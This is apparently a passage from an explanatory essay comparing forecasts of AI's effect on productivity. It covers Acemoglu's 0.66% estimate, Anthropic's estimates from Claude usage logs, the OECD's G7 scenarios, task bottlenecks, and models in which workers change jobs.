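The economist Charles Hulten published the theorem behind this multiplication in 1978. It holds that if markets are competitive and efficient, a small improvement in one activity raises the productivity of the whole economy by the size of the improvement times the activity's share of the economy. Applied to tasks:

growth in total factor productivity ≈ Σ (task's share of GDP × cost saving on the task)

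Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to the labour and capital that produce it. If translating manuals made up 0.1% of GDP and AI cut its cost by 20%, TFP would rise by 0.02%. The total gain across all tasks is the affected share of GDP times the average saving.

When the changes are small, the forecaster doesn't need to know what translation agencies do with the money they save. In an efficient economy, an extra dollar is worth about the same wherever someone spends it, so small shifts of resources add almost nothing. This doesn't hold for large changes. If AI makes a task five times as fast, how firms rearrange the rest of the work can matter a great deal.

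### Acemoglu's 0.66%

The best-known forecast of this kind is by Daron Acemoglu, who also co-wrote the model of displacement and reinstatement. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first circulated in 2024, combined these inputs:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed to AI | 19.9% | Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 ratings of O*NET tasks |
| Share of exposed work that firms could profitably give to AI within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
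| Saving in labour costs | 27% | Average of two experiments, in customer service and writing |

Multiplying the first two figures gives the affected share, 0.199 × 0.23 = 4.6%. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the work, so a 27% saving on labour becomes a 14.4% saving overall. Since 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, TFP would be 0.66% higher after ten years, or less than 0.07 points a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. Allowing for harder tasks brought the estimate below 0.53%.

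In Acemoglu's calculation, only the 19.9% comes from exposure scores, and the result is proportional to it. Yin, Vu and Persico found that newer language models rated from 14% to 51% of the average job's tasks as exposed. Using those figures instead gives productivity forecasts of 0.46% and 1.69%. This is only a rough test, since Acemoglu weighted tasks by their economic value and the newer figures are averages over jobs.

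The 23% figure is more outdated. It covers systems that interpret images, which companies often had to build for one purpose. A chatbot can help with many tasks as soon as someone subscribes. Bick and colleagues found that 45% of US workers already used generative AI for their jobs by May 2026. Using AI doesn't necessarily produce a profitable saving, but a forecast made today would probably start from a higher number.

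### What the multiplication leaves out

A product of two averages can't include work that isn't on the list. The main omissions push the result in different directions:

| Omission | Effect on the forecast | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Useful new tasks and products | Too low | Cheap translation lets a small pump maker sell in Finland for the first time |
| Reorganised production | Usually too low | A translator checks three AI steps at once instead of one at a time |
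| Supervising AI | Too high | A translator spends hours a week maintaining glossaries and testing the system |
| Harmful new tasks | Too low for GDP, too high for welfare | A company pays people to run manipulative advertising |

Supervision could greatly reduce the forecast gains. In the earlier example of a 40-hour week, it cut the translator's saving from 25% to 10%. If every affected job lost the same proportion, Acemoglu's 0.66% estimate would fall to about 0.26%. That adjustment would be too large, though, because experiments that time people until they finish already include some of the checking.

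Acemoglu leaves useful new tasks out of the headline figure. He accepts that AI could create them, for instance by giving nurses or electricians better information, but argues that the industry would first have to shift its focus away from automation.

He treats harmful new tasks separately, in a calculation based on research into social media, where people may pay for something they would prefer nobody had. In his illustration, such tasks raise GDP by 2% and lower welfare by 0.72%. The numbers are speculative, but any productivity forecast can mistake harmful work for a gain. If one company hires people to generate fake reviews with AI and another hires people to remove them, both add to GDP, but customers are no better off.

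### Anthropic's estimates from usage logs

In November 2025, Anthropic used 100,000 Claude conversations instead of the ratings and experiments. Claude estimated how long each task would take a person with and without its help. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes unaided, and Claude cut the time by about 80%.

Anthropic matched conversations to O*NET tasks to estimate AI's effect on the whole economy. Claude estimated how workers divide their time, which O*NET doesn't record. PYMNTS explains in *Anthropic Says AI Could Nearly Double US Productivity Growth* that time saved on a task counts for more if workers spend longer on that task or if their job makes up more of total payroll. The result, which Anthropic didn't present as a prediction, was 1.8 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year for ten years, roughly doubling the recent rate.

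Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, usually rises by more than TFP because firms also buy more equipment, so the 1.8 isn't directly comparable with Acemoglu's 0.07. Anthropic also adds up savings using logarithms, so a task that takes a fifth of the time counts as ln 5 = 1.61 rather than the 0.80 it would count as in Acemoglu's calculation. This makes little difference for savings as small as Acemoglu's (14.4% becomes about 16%), but it doubles the contribution of a task with an 80% saving.

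In January, Anthropic (2026) repeated the exercise with a million conversations and allowed for failed tasks by multiplying each task's saving by Claude's success rate. That lowered the estimate to 1.2 points a year. The estimate for the interface that businesses build into their own software fell from 1.8 to 1.0.

This correction may be too small. Suppose a translator needs four hours for a chapter by hand and 48 minutes with Claude, which succeeds two-thirds of the time. Multiplying the log saving by two-thirds implies an average of 1.4 hours per chapter. But if the translator has to redo every failed chapter from scratch, the average is 0.8 + 4/3 = 2.1 hours. Anthropic points out that its method makes sense if people use AI only for the parts of a task it does well. Someone who can tell in advance which parts those are will lose little time to failures.

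A much larger uncertainty comes from a threshold described in a footnote. The January estimate counts only O*NET tasks that appear at least 200 times in the million conversations, a cutoff Anthropic chose because it reproduced the earlier 1.8. Counting every task that appears at least 15 times raises the estimate to about 5 points a year. The tasks that appear 15 to 199 times therefore add more to the estimate than all the more common tasks combined, though they account for little of the usage. Fifteen conversations in a million are probably too few to show that AI speeds up a task for everyone who does it, and 200 may be too few as well.

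### How a slow task becomes a bottleneck

All these estimates assume that a saving on one task is worth the same whatever happens to the others. Anthropic also tested what happens without that assumption, using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At 1, savings add up as before. Below 1, the tasks are complements, and the ones AI doesn't speed up limit the gains from the rest.

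Suppose a translator of technical manuals spends 20 hours a week drafting and 20 hours settling unclear passages with engineers, and AI makes drafting five times as fast. If every manual needs both tasks in the same proportion, the work that used to take 40 hours now takes 4 + 20 = 24, so the translator can finish 67% more manuals in the same time. Even if drafting took no time, the work would still take 20 hours, so output could at most double.

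That assumes the translator can spend the hours saved on talking to engineers. If the engineers have no more time for questions, the drafts pile up and output doesn't rise.

Anthropic's formula averages the speed-ups using the original hours as weights, which amounts to keeping the hours for each task fixed. In Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, hours move to where they are most useful. Here is the increase in the translator's output under each approach:

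| Elasticity | Hours fixed | Hours free to move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (both tasks always needed in the same proportion) | 0% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 91% |
| 1 (savings add up) | 124% | 124% |
| 1.5 | 149% | 162% |

Moving hours between tasks helps most when the tasks depend strongly on each other. At an elasticity of 0.5, the translator's drafting time falls from half the week to 31%, and the rest of the week is spent with the engineers. An estimate that keeps the hours fixed therefore overstates the bottleneck, unless something outside the worker's control, such as the engineers' availability, prevents the worker from moving them.

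For the whole economy, an elasticity of 0.5 reduces Anthropic's estimate from 1.8 points to between 0.7 and 0.9. Allowing for failures as well brings it to 0.8 for the chat product and 0.6 for the business interface. An elasticity of 1.5, without allowing for failures, raises the estimate to between 2.2 and 2.6. Nobody has measured the elasticity for most occupations, and a task list contains no information about it.

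### The OECD's estimates for the G7

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) adapted Acemoglu's method for the OECD in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*. For each sector, they multiplied the gain for workers who use AI by the share of tasks exposed to AI and the share of firms that will have adopted it by 2034.

They set the gain at 30%, the average of the three most precise experimental results. They again take exposure from the 2023 ratings of O*NET tasks. It is between 50% and 80% in knowledge-intensive services such as finance, and between about 10% and 30% in sectors such as farming and construction. The low end of each range is for a language model alone, and the high end is for one with extra software built around it.

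To measure adoption, the researchers counted only firms that use AI in their core business, not those where an employee occasionally drafts an email with a chatbot. They assumed AI would spread as slowly as electricity, as fast as mobile phones, or at an intermediate pace, like computers and the internet. Under these assumptions, adoption by 2034 reaches 30% to about 60% in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany, and 15% to 50% in France, Italy and Japan.

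| Scenario | Extra labour productivity growth a year, across the G7 |
|---|---|
| Slow adoption, language models alone | 0.2 to 0.4 points |
| Medium adoption, with extra software | 0.5 to 1.0 points |
| Fast adoption, with extra software | 0.8 to 1.3 points |

The United States and Britain gain most, partly because the five most exposed sectors make up almost a quarter of their economies, compared with around 15% in Japan, Italy and Germany. Using O*NET for all seven countries also assumes that a bank clerk in Osaka divides the day as one in Ohio does, which may not be true.

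The OECD paper *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (2025) puts the US gain at 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points of TFP a year. This estimate allows a fairer comparison with Acemoglu's and is about 4.5 to 10.6 times his figure.

The difference in estimated cost savings, 30% against Acemoglu's 14.4%, accounts for a factor of about two. Hardly any of this difference comes from using different experiments, because Acemoglu started from a similar figure, 27%. He then assumed that AI saves only labour, while Filippucci and colleagues reason that a worker who finishes sooner also frees the computer and the office. If we work backwards from their results, AI would affect roughly 10% to 23% of the economy, compared with Acemoglu's 4.6%. This accounts for the remaining factor of two to five, which reflects both how capable the software is and how many firms adopt it.

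The OECD's 30% figure is uncertain. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found gains of 20% to 60% in controlled experiments but only 15% to 30% in real workplaces, and over 70% of the experiments they reviewed covered simple tasks. Using 15% instead would halve all the OECD's results.

Bottlenecks can also arise between sectors. If AI makes consulting cheaper but not haircuts, haircuts become relatively expensive and may take up more of people's spending, so the economy shifts towards work that AI hasn't made more productive. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, found that the effect stays small if customers switch readily to what has become cheaper, or if workers and capital can move freely between sectors.

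### When workers can change jobs

In Althoff and Reichardt's model, workers can change occupation as well as move hours between tasks, and they learn skills from demanding work. AI can automate a task, make people faster at it, or simplify it so that less skilled people can do it. The researchers used a survey that has followed the same Americans since 1979 to estimate how skills affect pay.

With moderate progress in AI, average wages rise by 28%. Automation and faster work account for most of that increase, while simplification mainly narrows the gap between high and low pay. Simplification also lowers average skills, because people who do easier tasks learn less, and a fixed list of tasks would not capture this effect.

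These are changes in wages rather than forecasts of annual growth, so they aren't directly comparable with the OECD's figures. They also depend heavily on adoption. The 28% gain assumes that everybody uses AI. When the researchers added the costs of adopting it, estimated from how unevenly workers use AI today, the average gain shrank to 0.3%. Althoff and Reichardt therefore see lowering those costs as an important way for governments to raise wages, especially for less skilled workers.

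The model mainly reorganises workers and keeps each occupation's original set of tasks, so no new tasks appear and no existing ones merge. Once AI can do a task more cheaply than a person, it does the whole task and the worker spends no time on it. The model therefore can't represent translators who spend half the week checking machine drafts, although much of the benefit of hybrid work may depend on how long that checking takes.

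### How much of the spread comes from the task list

Changing Acemoglu's inputs one at a time shows roughly which ones matter. The first row below assumes that O*NET omits a fifth of all work, which is about the share of workers' reported tasks that it didn't cover in the TaskNet study.

| Input changed | New value | TFP gain after ten years (originally 0.66%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks missing from the list | A fifth of work, with none of it exposed or all of it | 0.53% to 1.19% |
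| Who rates the tasks | 14% or 51% of work exposed | 0.46% to 1.69% |
| Share of exposed work that uses AI | 30% or 60%, as in the OECD's US scenarios | 0.86% to 1.72% |
| What AI saves | Capital as well as labour | 1.24% |

The first range is probably too wide, because TaskNet's missing tasks raised some exposure scores and lowered others. If these effects partly cancel out, the total would be closer to 0.66%.

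Acemoglu and the OECD team used the same ratings of the same task list, so gaps in the list can't explain why their results differ by a factor of up to ten. That difference comes from assumptions about what the software can do, how many firms adopt it, and whether time saved also saves capital. Anthropic's estimates of 1.8 and 0.6 also share a task list, and differ because of failures and bottlenecks. The categories do contribute to the gap between 1.8 and 5, which depends on how many conversations an O*NET task needs before it counts.

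A narrower range of forecasts wouldn't reveal an error they all share. They could all be too high because they leave out supervision, or too low because they leave out new products. Measured productivity can't yet show whether either is true. The OECD noted in 2026 that clear signs of economy-wide gains from AI are still difficult to detect in official statistics.
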